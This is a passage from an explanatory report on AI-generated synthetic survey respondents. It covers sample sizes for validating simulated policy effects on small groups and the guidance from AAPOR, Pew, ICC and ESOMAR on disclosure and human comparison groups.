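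Without such a record, the organisation needs data from people who have received the intervention. Persson and colleagues suggest sizing a pilot study by weighing its cost against the expected cost of a wrong decision. If sending a useless letter to everyone would waste £1 million, a £10,000 pilot is worth running if it lowers the probability of that mistake by more than one percentage point. A decision that costs little and is easy to reverse may not need a pilot.

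National results can't validate a policy's simulated effect on a small group, for the same reason that national totals can't validate the group's simulated opinions. An experiment needs about 4,800 members of the group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in bookings from 40% to 44%. If the group makes up 5% of the population, an ordinary random sample would need about 96,000 people to include that many. Rothschild and colleagues suspect that synthetic responses are least accurate for the populations that cost most to reach. A department that can't afford the experiment could introduce the policy in randomly chosen areas first and compare them with the others before extending it. With few areas the estimate would be imprecise, but it would come from the people the policy affects.

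### Rules and guidance from professional bodies

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, the main US body for survey researchers, ranks synthetic responses as the riskiest of the core uses of AI in surveys (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues). Testing a questionnaire carries the least risk, filling in missing answers carries more, and replacing human respondents carries the most. The task force says researchers who replace respondents should ideally still include at least some people for comparison. It also warns against assuming that good performance on one task will carry over to another, or that a system will perform as well in future as it did in the past. Companies update their models without notice, so an earlier validation may no longer apply.

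AAPOR's members amended *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) in June 2026. Under the code, only human beings count as participants or respondents, and researchers should not call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". Anyone who reports such data must explain how they generated the responses, give the number of human responses, and state the AI tools' limitations. They must also disclose what the AI did and how people checked it, or state that they don't know. These duties apply to both published results and results for private clients.

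Pew Research Center does not use AI to simulate public opinion, says Courtney Kennedy, its vice president of methods, in *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Market researchers have been more permissive. The 2025 edition of the code shared by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) and ESOMAR, an international market research association, stresses transparency and human oversight, according to ICC's *Marketing and advertising*. ESOMAR has also published questions for buyers of synthetic data to discuss with suppliers, and Research World's *World Standards Day 2025* (2025) recommends them.

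AAPOR's code doesn't specify what a validation must measure or set a maximum error for simulated effects. A company could therefore meet its duty to disclose its checks by reporting a high GSS score. But the code also forbids researchers to imply more confidence than their data and methods warrant, and a company would probably breach that clause if it used the score to vouch for a simulated treatment effect. A client can check how accurate the company's simulated effects are by asking for its errors on interventions that were in neither the model's training data nor the calibration data.
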